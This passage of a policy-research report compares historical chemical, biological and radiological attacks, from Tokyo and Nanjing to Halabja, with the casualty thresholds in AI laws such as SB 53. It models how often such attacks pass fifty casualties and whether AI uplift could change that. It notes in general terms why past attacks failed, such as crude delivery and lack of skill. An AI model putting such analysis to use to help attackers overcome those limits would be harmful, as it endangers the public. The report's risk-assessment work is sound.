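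An illness is easy to attribute to radiation when the dose was very large. The Russian truck driver developed a serious bone-marrow disease after eight months of treatment, and few people would doubt that radiation caused it. In Goiânia, doctors estimated doses from chromosome damage in more than 110 blood samples. Years later, these estimates could help show which patients had received enough radiation to make it a likely cause of their cancer. The highest strict total for the accident is 32, so another 19 people with cancers caused by the caesium would raise it to 51.

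Attributing cases to radiation is also easier when the disease is otherwise rare. After the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, one assessment in a table published by the National Academies attributed 55 thyroid cancers among children in Russia's Bryansk province to radioactive iodine. Those cases alone would exceed fifty. But the table lists several conflicting assessments of Chernobyl's effects, which shows how hard it is to agree on the total even after a very large release.

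It is close to impossible to attribute common cancers to a small dose of radiation. Suppose a dirty bomb exposes 100,000 people and raises each person's lifetime chance of cancer from 40% to 40.1%. It would cause about 100 extra cancers, twice the threshold. But about 40,000 of these people would have developed cancer anyway, and chance could easily make that number 150 higher or lower. Researchers comparing them with a similar unexposed group would probably not notice the extra cases.

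No individual patient could prove the cause either. For any one of the roughly 40,100 people with cancer, the chance that the bomb caused it would be about one in 400. A civil court usually asks whether something more likely than not caused an illness, which for a cancer means that the dose must have at least doubled the patient's risk. None of the 100 extra cancers that the bomb caused would meet that test.

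A developer assessing the risk beforehand can calculate that a plan would probably cause about 100 cancers without knowing who will fall ill. Because catastrophic risk depends on what is foreseeable, the developer arguably must plan for such an attack even if nobody could later identify a single victim. But if cancers were the only harm, the duty to report an incident might never arise.

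## Other chemical attacks near the line, and those that killed more than fifty

Poison gas usually makes people ill within hours, so its victims are easier to count than people who may develop cancer years after a radiological release. Some attackers have combined gas with explosives, however, which can make it hard to tell which of the two hurt the victims. Several armed groups, and one shopkeeper acting out of jealousy, have carried out chemical attacks that came close to the fifty-casualty threshold or passed it on some readings. Governments carried out most of the releases that clearly killed more than fifty people.

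### Chlorine at a Sri Lankan army base

In June 1990 the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army fighting Sri Lanka's government, released chlorine at a besieged military base in East Kiran. According to Small Wars Journal's *Chemical Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors in Combat* (2026), the base had a garrison of 60, and some of the men fell unconscious. The wind then changed and blew the gas back towards the Tigers. Most of the ill effects wore off within four hours, and the article concludes that the gas caused no casualties.

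Other sources disagree. *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages* (Honeyman, Heslop and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 uses of chemical weapons since antiquity, lists one death and 40 injuries at East Kiran. *Chemical Weapons in Sri Lanka*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, reports that nobody has yet found strong evidence of chemical weapons use in the war.

The highest count is 41 casualties, ten short of the 51 needed to meet the threshold. California's criminal-law definition includes loss of consciousness, so the attack could have met the threshold under it if nearly the whole garrison had lost consciousness, but none of these sources describes that.

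### The chlorine truck bombs in Iraq

Between October 2006 and June 2007, insurgents in Iraq set off vehicle bombs that carried chlorine. Honeyman and colleagues count 15 attacks, with 115 people killed and 854 injured. The average was about 65 casualties per attack, but three of the trucks caused roughly 500 of the injuries, so most attacks were well below that average.

The explosions probably caused most of the deaths, while the gas mainly caused breathing trouble, vomiting and sore eyes. Separating the two kinds of harm can therefore change the result for a single attack considerably. The figures below come from reports made at the time, with ranges where those reports conflict.

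| Attack in 2007 | Dead | Hurt | Blast and gas together | Gas alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramadi, 28 January | 16 | No figure | At least 16 | No deaths |
| Taji, 20 February | 4 to 9 | 140 to 148 | 144 to 157 | Up to 148 ill |
| Ramadi, 6 April | 27 | 30 in hospital with blast wounds, others short of breath | At least 57 | No figure |
| Abu Sayda, 15 May | 32 to 45 | 50 to 60 | 82 to 105 | No figure |
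| US base in Diyala, 3 June | 0 | 62 | 62 | 62 ill, none seriously |

If blast casualties count, the April attack in Ramadi meets the threshold on the admission reading, with 27 dead and 30 in hospital. The Abu Sayda market bombing probably meets it even on the strict reading, since between six and nineteen serious injuries among the survivors would be enough. If only gas casualties count, there is no evidence that either attack reached the threshold. Iraqi and American military sources at first denied that the Abu Sayda bomb contained chlorine.

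Excluding the blast makes much less difference for the Taji and Diyala attacks. Both pass on the broad reading if the people who fell ill needed treatment. On the strict reading, the Diyala attack fails, and the Taji attack passes only if there were dozens of life-threatening injuries, which the reports do not mention.

SB 53 can support either counting the blast deaths or excluding them. The explosion released the chlorine, so one could treat the truck as a single chemical weapon and count everyone it killed. The argument for excluding the blast deaths is stronger, because the statute requires the developer's conduct to contribute materially to the deaths and injuries, not just to the weapon. Iraqi insurgents already knew how to build truck bombs, so a model that had advised them only on the chlorine would have contributed little to the blast deaths. Counting all blast deaths would also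 mean that adding useless chlorine to an ordinary bomb could turn help with that bomb into a catastrophic risk, even though conventional explosives are not on the statute's list of weapons.

Honeyman and colleagues wrongly list 350 deaths and no injuries for these bombings on 16 March 2007. Reports from the time describe two truck bombs in and near Falluja that day, one of which left about 100 people with signs of chlorine exposure, while the other injured 250. They put the deaths at eight at most. The 350 were almost certainly injuries entered in the deaths column. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025) gives 36 as the most deaths from any one chlorine attack in the Global Terrorism Database.

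### The Islamic State's chemical attacks

The Islamic State, the jihadist group that held large parts of Iraq and Syria in the mid-2010s, used chlorine and mustard gas in combat at least 76 times between 2014 and 2017, according to an article in Small Wars Journal. Mustard gas blisters the skin and damages the eyes and lungs. Most of the attacks were crude, and according to the article they did more psychological than physical harm.

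In August 2015 the group fired about 45 mortar shells at Kurdish troops near Makhmur in northern Iraq. Kurdish officials reported that gas from the shells had affected around 60 soldiers, four of them seriously. The attack meets the threshold on the broad reading if nearly all 60 needed treatment, but it caused only about four casualties on the strict reading.

In March 2016, a larger attack hit the town of Taza, near Kirkuk. Honeyman and colleagues count one death and 600 injuries, though other reports give 600 as the maximum. The broad total is very probably well over fifty. On the strict reading, the attack meets the threshold only if about one in twelve of the injured suffered lasting harm. That is possible with a blistering agent, which can scar the lungs, but no follow-up of the victims has been published.

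The highest injury count comes from October 2016, when fighters set fire to sulphur stocks near Mosul and the smoke injured about 1,500 people and killed two. Honeyman and colleagues list the agent as mustard gas in one place and burning sulphur in another. Burning sulphur produces an irritant smoke, not mustard gas, so a court would first have to decide whether a burning stockpile is a chemical weapon. The case for calling it one depends on whether the fighters meant to hurt people with the smoke or only to hide from aircraft.

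### The Nanjing poisoning and other poisoned food

In September 2002 Chen Zhengping, who owned a snack shop near Nanjing in eastern China, put rat poison in a rival's breakfast food. The Irish Times' *Death sentence as 42 die after rival's food is poisoned* reports that he confessed to doing it because he was jealous of the other shop's success. The poison was tetramine, which many countries have banned. *Tetramine poisoning in China* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2014) gives a total of 395 victims, 42 of whom died.

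The best-supported death toll is 42, which appears both in reports of the trial and in the later medical study. Among other accounts, VOA's *Chinese Snack Shop Owner Sentenced to Death for Poisoning Deaths* gives at least 38, and Nation's Restaurant News' *Chen Zhengping* (2002), published within days of the poisoning, gives "as many as 49". ChinaFile (2005) gives about one hundred in a brief account that cites no source. Officials tried to hide the case at first, as The Independent also reported, so some distrust of their numbers is reasonable.

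The poisoning killed 42 people, nine short of the threshold on the deaths-only reading. It very probably meets the threshold on the strict reading, because only nine of the 353 survivors would have to count. Tetramine can cause coma, permanent damage to the nervous system, and seizures that are hard to stop. VOA describes about 300 people as seriously ill.

SB 53's definition might still not have covered a developer whose model had helped Chen. Putting ready-made rat poison into food takes no expert knowledge, so the help would hardly have been "expert-level assistance". There is a good argument that the poisoned food was a chemical weapon, for the same reason that salmonella on a salad bar is probably a biological one. Chen's motive would not have mattered, because the statute has no motive requirement.

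Two smaller poisonings were closer to the threshold. On 1 January 1994, poisoned champagne killed at least five people and injured 53 in Dushanbe, Tajikistan, in an attack on Russian forces that Honeyman and colleagues attribute to the Tajik opposition. Castro-Delgado and colleagues give 15 deaths and 53 injuries as the highest figures for any cyanide attack in the database, probably referring to the same event. On the strict reading, the attack would pass if 46 of the injured counted as seriously hurt, or 36 if the higher death toll is right. In the Philippine city of Zamboanga in 1987, someone contaminated water used by the police, killing 19 people and injuring 140. That attack would pass on the same reading if 32 of the injured counted as seriously hurt.

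### Five releases that killed more than fifty

All five of the following releases pass the threshold on the deaths-only reading, even with the lowest credible toll.

| Event | Kind of event | Deaths | Injured survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halabja, Iraq, 1988 | State attack | 3,200 to 5,000 | 7,000 to 10,000 |
| Ghouta, Syria, 2013 | State attack | 350 to 1,429 | Several thousand |
| Khan Shaykhun, Syria, 2017 | State attack | About 80 to 100 | About 300 or more |
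| Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, 1979 | Accident in a state programme | At least 64 to 66 | About 11 to 32 |
| Moscow theatre, Russia, 2002 | Police action | 125 to 205, or 244 | Several hundred |

On 16 March 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War, Iraqi aircraft dropped mustard gas and nerve agents on Halabja, a Kurdish town that Iranian troops had occupied. Ten years after the attack, doctors were still treating at least 700 survivors for severe after-effects. The ranges in the table come from NPR Illinois (2013), and Honeyman and colleagues use the highest figure in each.

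On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, an opposition-held area outside Damascus. British intelligence put the deaths at 350 or more, and the United States government put them at 1,429. Honeyman and colleagues report at least 1,514 deaths from all 222 confirmed chemical attacks in the Syrian war. If 1,429 people had died in Ghouta, the other 221 attacks would have killed only 85, so either the American figure is too high or the total for the war is too low. The Syrian government denied responsibility for both Ghouta and the 2017 sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, but UN investigators blamed it for the Khan Shaykhun attack.

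In April 1979 anthrax spores accidentally escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and drifted over part of the city. Soviet doctors recorded 64 deaths among 96 patients, and a later American-led investigation identified at least 66 deaths. Because the release was accidental, it was not a CBR attack, but a similar accident could fall under SB 53. The law's weapons clause covers help with the "creation or release" of a weapon and does not require the release to be deliberate. If a model had given expert help to a weapons programme and an agent the programme made then leaked, the deaths could count toward the threshold.

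Chechen militants took a theatre audience hostage in Moscow in October 2002. Russian security forces pumped in a gas related to the opioid fentanyl to make the militants unconscious, and it killed many of the hostages. Honeyman and colleagues give 125 to 205 deaths in their text and 244 in their list of events. The larger figure may include the militants, about forty of whom died. In the text they also attribute the gas to the Chechens, although their list correctly attributes it to the Russians. A reader who saw only the text would think this was a terrorist attack that killed more than a hundred people.

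SB 53 excludes risks from lawful activity of the US federal government, so its definition might not cover a similar rescue by federal agents, but it would cover one by a foreign government.

### What governments had that terrorists lacked

Iraq had large stocks of military agents and an air force, and its planes attacked Halabja repeatedly over about five hours. Syria also had stocks of sarin and the means to deliver it. Aum Shinrikyo had neither large stocks nor a good way to deliver them on the day of the Tokyo attack. Governments could also run laboratories for years without fear of the police, and the laboratory at Sverdlovsk belonged to a programme with far more experienced staff than Aum's biologists.

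Military delivery alone did not ensure a high death toll, as Syria's use of chlorine illustrates. *Influence of Chlorinating Agents on the Formation of Stable Biomarkers in Hair* cites an assessment by Schneider and Lütkefend, who found good evidence for 336 chemical attacks in the war, 89% of them with chlorine. The paper reports over 180 direct deaths and more than 5,000 people needing medical treatment. These totals must be for chlorine alone, because the sarin attack on Ghouta killed more people. The roughly 300 chlorine attacks therefore killed fewer than one person each on average and left about 17 needing treatment, although the attackers had helicopters.

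The Islamic State had mustard gas, a military agent, and controlled whole cities, yet its deadliest known chemical attacks killed only a few people each. The death tolls in Halabja and Ghouta were high because trained crews delivered large quantities of a potent nerve agent.

The Moscow case was different because the security forces controlled the building, the victims could not leave, and the authorities were slow to tell doctors what the gas was. The death toll therefore depended more on the hostages' confinement and poor medical care than on superior weapons, and a non-state group could create both conditions.

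Armed groups may also gain access to large quantities of a chemical without making it. During the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s, the CIA noted a large chlorine plant in the contested area around Tuzla, in Bosnia. Small Wars Journal reports an intelligence estimate that a mass release could cause widespread death among the 230,000 people living within 20 kilometres. Several analysts have suggested that local forces threatened to release the chemicals. They never did, but the foreseeable harm from a release was far above the threshold.

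### Whether any terrorist attack has killed more than fifty people

The common claim that no terrorist CBR attack has killed more than fifty people depends on what counts as terrorism, what counts as an attack and whether the agent itself has to cause the deaths.

The Global Terrorism Database excludes attacks by states and requires a political, economic, religious or social goal pursued through fear, coercion or intimidation, as Shin, Hertelendy and colleagues explain in *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* (2023). If the definition of terrorism included attacks by governments, Halabja and Ghouta would each refute the claim. Nanjing would be an exception only if the definition included ordinary murder and ChinaFile's toll of about a hundred were right. Nanjing had nearly 400 casualties, but Shin and colleagues report that only three attacks in East Asia, all in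 Japan, caused more than 200, so the database seems to leave the poisoning out.

The chlorine bombings in Iraq killed 115 people, but they would be an exception only if one treated 15 attacks over nine months as a single attack and counted deaths from the blasts.

The database contains an apparent exception. Tin, Pepper and colleagues, who analysed its chemical attacks, give the largest death toll as 200, for the killing of members of a Ugandan cult in March 2000. The cult was the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God, in the district of Kasese. Its leaders apparently murdered their followers after predicting an apocalypse that did not come. Many victims died in a church fire that was set deliberately, and others in a series of poisonings and killings. Nobody has firmly identified a poison, and Honeyman and colleagues leave the number of deaths blank. Counting this as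 a chemical attack that killed more than fifty people requires including the fire deaths or assuming that poison killed at least 51. It is also hard to see whom the leaders were trying to intimidate.

Jonestown is a stronger candidate because cyanide clearly caused most of the deaths. In November 1978 more than 900 members of the Peoples Temple, an American religious group, died at their settlement in Guyana. Honeyman and colleagues give 913 deaths and call it a mass suicide, but about 300 of the dead were children, who could not have consented, and armed guards surrounded many of the adults. The children's deaths alone make this a mass killing with a chemical, at about six times the threshold.

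Calling Jonestown terrorism requires a broader definition that includes leaders who kill their own followers for a religious or political cause. Jonestown arguably meets even the database's definition, since the group's leader, Jim Jones, described the deaths as a protest against the outside world. The database's highest toll for cyanide is 15, so it does not seem to list Jonestown as a chemical attack. Leaving out Jonestown while including the Ugandan killings is difficult to justify, since the two events were so similar.

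A third possible exception is the December 1999 attack on a naval base and army barracks in Juradó, Colombia, by the FARC, a Marxist guerrilla army. Honeyman and colleagues attribute 65 deaths to the FARC's tear-gas grenades, and Castro-Delgado and colleagues give the same number as the highest toll for tear gas. Tear gas rarely kills, and this was an armed assault on a military base, so bullets and explosives very probably caused most of the deaths. The attack is an exception only if every death counts in any attack that involves a chemical.

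The last candidate is harder to dismiss because its source does not identify the attack. Castro-Delgado and colleagues give 60 as the highest number of deaths from an attack with nerve agents or organophosphates, a group of chemicals that includes many pesticides. It cannot be the Tokyo subway attack, which killed fourteen people, and no non-state attack in Honeyman and colleagues' list matches it. The figure may be a data error, since Castro-Delgado and colleagues also give a total of only 44 deaths for all 353 attacks. Until someone identifies the attack, the claim remains slightly uncertain.

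The claim is probably true if narrowed to say that no non-state group pursuing a political or religious cause has killed more than fifty outsiders in one attack through the agent alone. The AI laws omit most of those qualifications. Their casualty test applies regardless of the attacker's motive or whether the victims belonged to the attacker's own group, so the deaths at Jonestown would easily meet it.

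## The cases side by side, and how often attacks pass fifty casualties

Among the attacks by terrorists, insurgents and lone offenders, only the killings at Jonestown clearly pass the fifty-casualty threshold on deaths alone. Counting injuries changes the result for most of the others. The table below treats each event as a single incident and covers only the size of the harm. The injury column excludes the dead, though it may include three people in Matsumoto and Tokyo whom officials later added to the death tolls. Where it has three figures, they are for the strict, admission and broad readings, in that order.

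| Case | Deaths | Serious injuries | Property loss | Deaths-only | Strict | Admission | Broad | Property test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Dalles, 1984 | 0 | A few / 45 / several hundred | Small | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Matsumoto, 1994 | 8 | About 13 / 58 / 272 | Small | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tokyo, 1995 | 14 | 54 / 493 / 1,038 | Small | No | Very probably | Yes | Yes | No |
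| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 | At least 6 / at least 9 / 17 | About $320 million, or over $1 billion (FBI) | No | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Nanjing, 2002 | 42 | About 300 / no figure / up to 353 | Small | No | Very probably | Very probably | Yes | No |
| London polonium, 2006 | 1 | 0 / up to 13 / up to 13 | No total | No | No | No | No | Very probably not |
| Taji chlorine bomb, 2007 | 4 to 9 | No figure / no figure / up to 148 | No figure | No | Probably not | Unclear | Probably | No |
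| Abu Sayda bomb, 2007, with blast | 32 to 45 | No figure / no figure / 50 to 60 | No figure | No | Probably | Probably | Yes | No |
| Taza, 2016 | 1 | No figure / no figure / up to 600 | No figure | No | Unclear | Unclear | Very probably | No |
| Goiânia, 1987 (accident) | 4 | Up to 28 / 16 / 42 to 125 | No total | No | No | No | Probably | Probably not |
| Jonestown, 1978 | Over 900 | Few | Small | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
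| Halabja, 1988 | 3,200 to 5,000 | 7,000 to 10,000 hurt | No figure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Ghouta, 2013 | 350 to 1,429 | Several thousand hurt | No figure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | 80 to 100 | About 300 hurt | No figure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 (accident) | 64 to 66 | 11 to 32 | No figure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
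| Moscow theatre, 2002 | 125 to 244 | Several hundred hurt | No figure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

### Which results are secure

The results are firmest when only deaths are counted. Nanjing and Abu Sayda have the highest death tolls among the attacks below the threshold, and only an unsourced figure of about one hundred deaths for Nanjing would put either above it. The last six events pass the threshold even on their lowest credible death tolls.

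The anthrax letters and the London poisoning fall short of the fifty-casualty threshold under any definition of serious injury. The letters are also the only case with a serious dispute about property damage, because the FBI's figure is about three times the best estimate of the clean-up cost.

Better records would probably not settle whether Matsumoto passes the threshold, because that depends on whether a hospital stay makes an injury serious. The result for Abu Sayda depends on a different legal question, whether people hurt by the explosion count as victims of a chemical weapon.

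A small correction could change other results. Six more hospital admissions would bring The Dalles to fifty-one. Tokyo passes the threshold on the strict reading only if more than half of the severe cases count, which is likely but not certain. For Taji and Taza, nobody has published the medical follow-up that would show how many victims recovered fully.

The European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the London poisoning in 2021. Without that case and Jonestown, the table has eight attacks, all by non-state groups or individuals. None of the eight meets the fifty-casualty threshold on deaths alone, but seven meet it, or probably meet it, on the broad reading.

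### The same cases at one hundred

The first version of New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 3444 set the threshold at 100 or more. Matsumoto reaches that only on the broad reading, since the admission reading gives at most 66 casualties. Tokyo becomes doubtful on the strict reading. The dead, critical and severe cases total at most 68, so at least 32 other survivors would need to have lasting harm. That is possible, given how many reported numbness years later, but it would be hard to prove.

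Nanjing still very probably passes on the strict reading, because 58 of its 353 survivors would be enough. It is the only one of the eight attacks that we can say passes with any confidence. Abu Sayda reaches 100 only on the highest counts of both dead and injured. On the broad reading, the results for The Dalles, Taji and Taza don't change, but Goiânia would pass only if at least 100 of the 129 people whom doctors referred for care counted as casualties.

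Raising the threshold from fifty casualties to 100 would change the result most for Sverdlovsk. On every reading, it passes at fifty but fails at 100, because Soviet doctors recorded only 96 patients, including the dead. Khan Shaykhun would fail at 100 if only deaths counted, unless the highest death toll is right, but on the other readings its injured survivors would very probably take it past 100.

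### What the databases count

These cases are well known largely because they hurt or frightened many people, so they cannot show how often CBR attacks pass the threshold. Databases give a better idea because they also include attacks that hurt nobody. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, maintains the two main ones. The Global Terrorism Database (GTD) covers terrorism of all kinds since 1970. The other covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear events by non-state actors since 1990, including plots that never became attacks. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced an early version of this second database, with 517 events.

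The newest figures come from Binder (2025), in *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal*. By 2024 the specialist database had 593 events, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. More than four in five of these used a chemical, 28 used a biological agent, and fewer than 2% used radioactive material. The agents injured people in 159 cases (56%) and killed people in 65 (23%). Binder's summary incorrectly gives the share with deaths as 31.3%.

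At most 44% of the attacks therefore hurt nobody. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because some attacks may have killed their only victims, and there was too little public information to count the injured in 38 cases. Deaths are even rarer in biological attacks. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, including hoaxes and threats, in which only the anthrax letters killed anyone.

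Average casualties vary widely between studies, even when they use the same database. *Characterizing Chemical Terrorism Incidents Collected by the Global Terrorism Database, 1970-2015* (Santos, El Zahran and colleagues, 2019) reports seven deaths per chemical attack. *Chemical Agent Use in Terrorist Events* (Tin and Ciottone, 2022) counts the same number of attacks over a slightly longer period, but its totals work out at about one death per attack. Most of the gap comes from about six nerve-gas incidents, which Santos and colleagues report killed an average of 224 people each. No non-state group has killed that many people with nerve gas, so their data very probably include a government attack such as Ghouta.

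For comparison, *Half-a-Century of Terrorist Attacks* (Tin, Margus and Ciottone, 2021) calculated averages for terrorism as a whole. Most of the other averages in this table come from dividing the totals in each study.

| Study | Data | Events | Deaths per event | Injuries per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tin and colleagues | GTD, 1970–2018, all CBR attacks | 390 | 2.4 | 36 |
| Santos and colleagues | GTD, 1970–2015, chemical | 292 | 7 | 51 |
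| Tin and Ciottone | GTD, 1970–2019, chemical as main weapon | 292 | 1.0 | 45 |
| Tin and colleagues | Specialist database, 1990–2020, with plots | 565 | 1.7 | 14 |
| Binder | Specialist database, 1990–2024, attacks only | 284 | 1.9 | At least 21 |
| Tin and colleagues | GTD, 1970–2019, all terrorism | 168,003 | 2.1 | 3.2 |

Some of the deaths in these figures had little to do with the chemical or germ. The study of all 390 CBR attacks includes 921 deaths in chemical attacks, while Tin and Ciottone, who counted only attacks with a chemical as the main weapon, found 284. Binder counts 546 deaths from the agents themselves, while an earlier study of the same database counted 980 deaths in total over a shorter period. Deaths from bombs and bullets probably account for much of both gaps.

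The averages also depend heavily on the Tokyo attack. The GTD records 5,500 injuries from that attack, which is 39% of the injuries from all 390 CBR attacks. Without it, the average falls from 36 injuries per attack to 22. Of the 292 attacks that Tin and Ciottone counted, 88 used acid, tear gas, or pepper spray or mace. These weapons, especially acid, can injure people badly, but they rarely cause fifty casualties.

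### Compared with bombs and guns

Chemical, biological and radiological attacks kill about as many people on average as other terrorist attacks, but injure around ten times as many. A rule that counts only deaths would therefore make them look about as harmful as other attacks.

Conventional attacks have passed fifty deaths many times. *50 Years of Mass-Fatality Terrorist Attacks* (Tin, Hertelendy et al., 2021) sorted the GTD's attacks from 1970 to 2019 by death toll. About half killed nobody, 405 killed between 51 and 100 people, and 149 killed more than 100. Bombings and armed assaults made up 60% of the attacks in the deadliest group.

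Those 554 attacks are about 0.35% of the attacks with a known toll, or one in 290. If CBR attacks were equally likely to kill more than fifty people, we would expect one or two cases among the 390 in the GTD, with about a one in four chance of none. Because there have been so few CBR attacks, the lack of an undisputed case is only weak evidence that these weapons are less able than bombs to kill on that scale.

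### How quickly larger attacks become rarer

Terrorist attacks vary in size far more than most everyday quantities do. Adult heights cluster around an average, and nobody is ten times as tall as anyone else. Death tolls have what statisticians call a heavy tail, which means that events many times larger than the average are rare but do occur. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, found that attacks since 1968 roughly follow a power law, a simple formula of this kind:

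P(x) ∝ x^(−α)

Here P(x) is the probability that an attack kills x people, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent α (alpha) measures how quickly attacks become rarer as they get deadlier. If α is 2.4, an attack that kills twenty people is about a fifth as common as one that kills ten. A smaller α means a heavier tail, with a larger share of very deadly attacks.

The formula does not fit the smallest attacks, so it needs a starting point, m. Among attacks that kill at least m people, the share that kill at least x is:

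(x/m)^(1−α)

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. They estimated the power-law exponent α at 2.4, plus or minus 0.1, for the 994 attacks with ten or more deaths. The expected share of those attacks with more than fifty deaths (at least 51) is (51/10)^(−1.4), or about 0.10, which is roughly 100 attacks. The margin of error on α gives a range of about 86 to 120.

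For 100 or more deaths, the share is 10^(−1.4), or about 0.04, which gives 40 attacks. Of every hundred attacks that kill at least ten people, about ten should kill more than fifty and about four should kill at least a hundred.

The GTD has 6,345 attacks with at least eleven deaths. The same exponent predicts that about 740 of them killed more than fifty people and 285 killed more than a hundred, but the actual numbers are 554 and 149. The predictions are the right order of magnitude but too high. Clauset and Woodard also found a thinner tail in the GTD, with an exponent of 2.91 for attacks that killed at least 39 people.

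Two other heavy-tailed formulas fitted the study's main data about as well as the power law. The choice of formula matters most for extreme events. Depending on the formula, the estimated chance of at least one attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001 in New York over the forty years studied was between 11% and 35%. The choice matters less at fifty deaths, because enough attacks of that size have occurred to constrain all three formulas.

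### Applying the formula to chemical and biological attacks

Bombs and guns account for 87% of the attacks that Clauset and colleagues analysed, so the overall exponent mostly describes those weapons. Only nineteen attacks, or 0.2%, were chemical or biological. Clauset and colleagues fitted a separate exponent of 1.5 to the total of dead and injured in these attacks, starting from a single casualty.

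An exponent that low means a very heavy tail. About 14% of chemical and biological attacks, or 51^(−0.5), would cause more than fifty casualties. For all weapons together, the figure is about 4% of attacks that hurt anyone. The casualty counts include every recorded injury, so they come closest to the broad reading. Raising the threshold to 100 would lower the chemical and biological share only to 10%, but would reduce the share for all weapons by nearly two thirds.

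Nineteen attacks are very few for such an estimate. The margin of error on the exponent is 0.2, which puts the share of attacks that pass fifty casualties between 6% and 31%. Tokyo accounts for 5,012 of the roughly 5,200 casualties. The average is 274 casualties per attack with Tokyo and 11 without it. Clauset and colleagues acknowledge that the Tokyo figure is too high.

The database also has large gaps. The other eighteen attacks caused only about 196 casualties in total, so they cannot include the salmonella poisonings in The Dalles, which had 751 victims. Before 1998 it covered mainly international attacks and left out many in which the attackers and victims came from the same country.

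Few attacks of any size use chemical or biological weapons, so a heavy tail does not make a huge attack with them likely. Clauset and Woodard estimated a chance of about 2% (range zero to 8.5%) of at least one such attack on the scale of 11 September between 1968 and 2007, compared with 37% for explosives.

### A rough rate for attacks that pass fifty casualties

No published study gives the share of CBR attacks with more than fifty dead and seriously injured, but Binder's figures allow a rough estimate. If 14% of the 159 attacks that injured people had passed fifty casualties, there would have been about 22 such attacks in 35 years.

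A direct count gives a lower number, with about ten attacks within the years and scope of the specialist database that passed, or probably passed, the threshold on the broad reading. They are the champagne poisoning in Dushanbe, Matsumoto, Tokyo, four chlorine bombings in Iraq in 2007 (Taji, two in and near Falluja, and the US base in Diyala), and the Islamic State's attacks at Makhmur, Taza and the sulphur stocks near Mosul. That is one every three or four years, and about 6% of the attacks that injured people. On the strict reading, only Tokyo very probably passes, though too little is known about the injuries in Dushanbe and Taza to rule them out.

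The direct count is probably too low, because it includes only attacks that someone reported in detail. Tin and colleagues warn that the specialist database may miss events in countries with weak or restricted news media. Reporting can also be uneven. Of the 24 events the database lists for China over 35 years, 22 come from 1998, when the government attributed them all to one group.

The number of attacks per year has also varied. Castro-Delgado and colleagues found 32 chemical attacks in the GTD for 2016 but only three to five a year in 2020 and 2021. According to Binder, every attack in the specialist database since 2021 took place in Ukraine or Russia.

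Calculations of this kind usually treat attacks as independent of one another. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, notes that other statisticians questioned this assumption when they discussed Clauset and Woodard's work. The assumption is plainly wrong for CBR attacks. Nine of the ten attacks in the direct count fall within the three main surges, which Binder traces to Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and its successor, the Islamic State, from 2014 to 2017.

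An average of one attack every three or four years is therefore a poor guide to any particular decade. Leaving aside any effect of AI help, the number of such attacks in the next ten years will depend largely on whether another group starts using these weapons repeatedly.

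## Whether the historical record predicts AI-assisted attacks

A common argument is that, with AI, future CBR attacks may hurt more people than past ones did. Most past attackers failed to kill many people because they lacked skill, materials or a good way to deliver the weapon, and AI models can supply some of what they lacked.

The argument is fairly strong for attackers who have some scientific training and money. It is weaker for complete beginners, who did much better on written tasks with AI help in recent trials but still mostly failed in the laboratory. It hardly applies to attacks like the Oregon poisonings, which needed little expertise.

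### How far past plots got

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) used figures from START's specialist database on plots in which someone apparently meant to release an agent. They left out vague plans and weapons meant only as threats.

| Weapon | Plots | Agent used | 100 or more casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
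| Chemical | 387 | 214 (55%) | 11 (3%) |
| Biological | 89 | 23 (26%) | 0 |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 (7%) | 0 |

Four of the biological plots caused ten or more casualties. The worst radiological plot caused exactly fifty. The database doesn't include the salmonella poisonings in The Dalles because it starts in 1990.

The direct count found ten attacks with more than fifty casualties, at most seven of which reached 100. The database lists eleven chemical attacks that reached 100, which suggests that the direct count was too low. However, some of the eleven may have reached 100 only because the database includes people hurt by explosions.

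Nearly half of past chemical plots never reached a release, and only about one release in twenty hurt a hundred people, so by that standard most attackers failed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a direct path from a capable model to the release of an agent and then to mass injury, whereas most past plots never caused mass injury. The paper also uses "catastrophic" for harm on the scale of several million deaths, so a researcher and a state legislator who both speak of catastrophic AI risk may mean very different attacks.

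### What the attackers lacked

| Case | What limited the harm | Was expert advice missing? |
|---|---|---|
| The Dalles, 1984 | The attackers did not set out to kill | No |
| Aum's biological programme | Too little practical skill | Yes |
| Tokyo, 1995 | Haste, poor sarin and crude delivery | Partly |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Few letters, and prompt antibiotics | Probably not |
| Nanjing, 2002 | The poison reached only people who ate the food | No |
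| Chlorine bombs in Iraq, 2006–07 | The gas rarely killed | Possibly |

Aum's work on bacteria is the only case here in which lack of expertise was clearly the main obstacle. Better advice might have helped the chemists who prepared the subway attack, but they would still have been short of time.

If the FBI is right that Ivins mailed the anthrax letters alone, the attack gives some idea of what one skilled person with good material can do. Others might be able to do something similar if AI could replace that skill.

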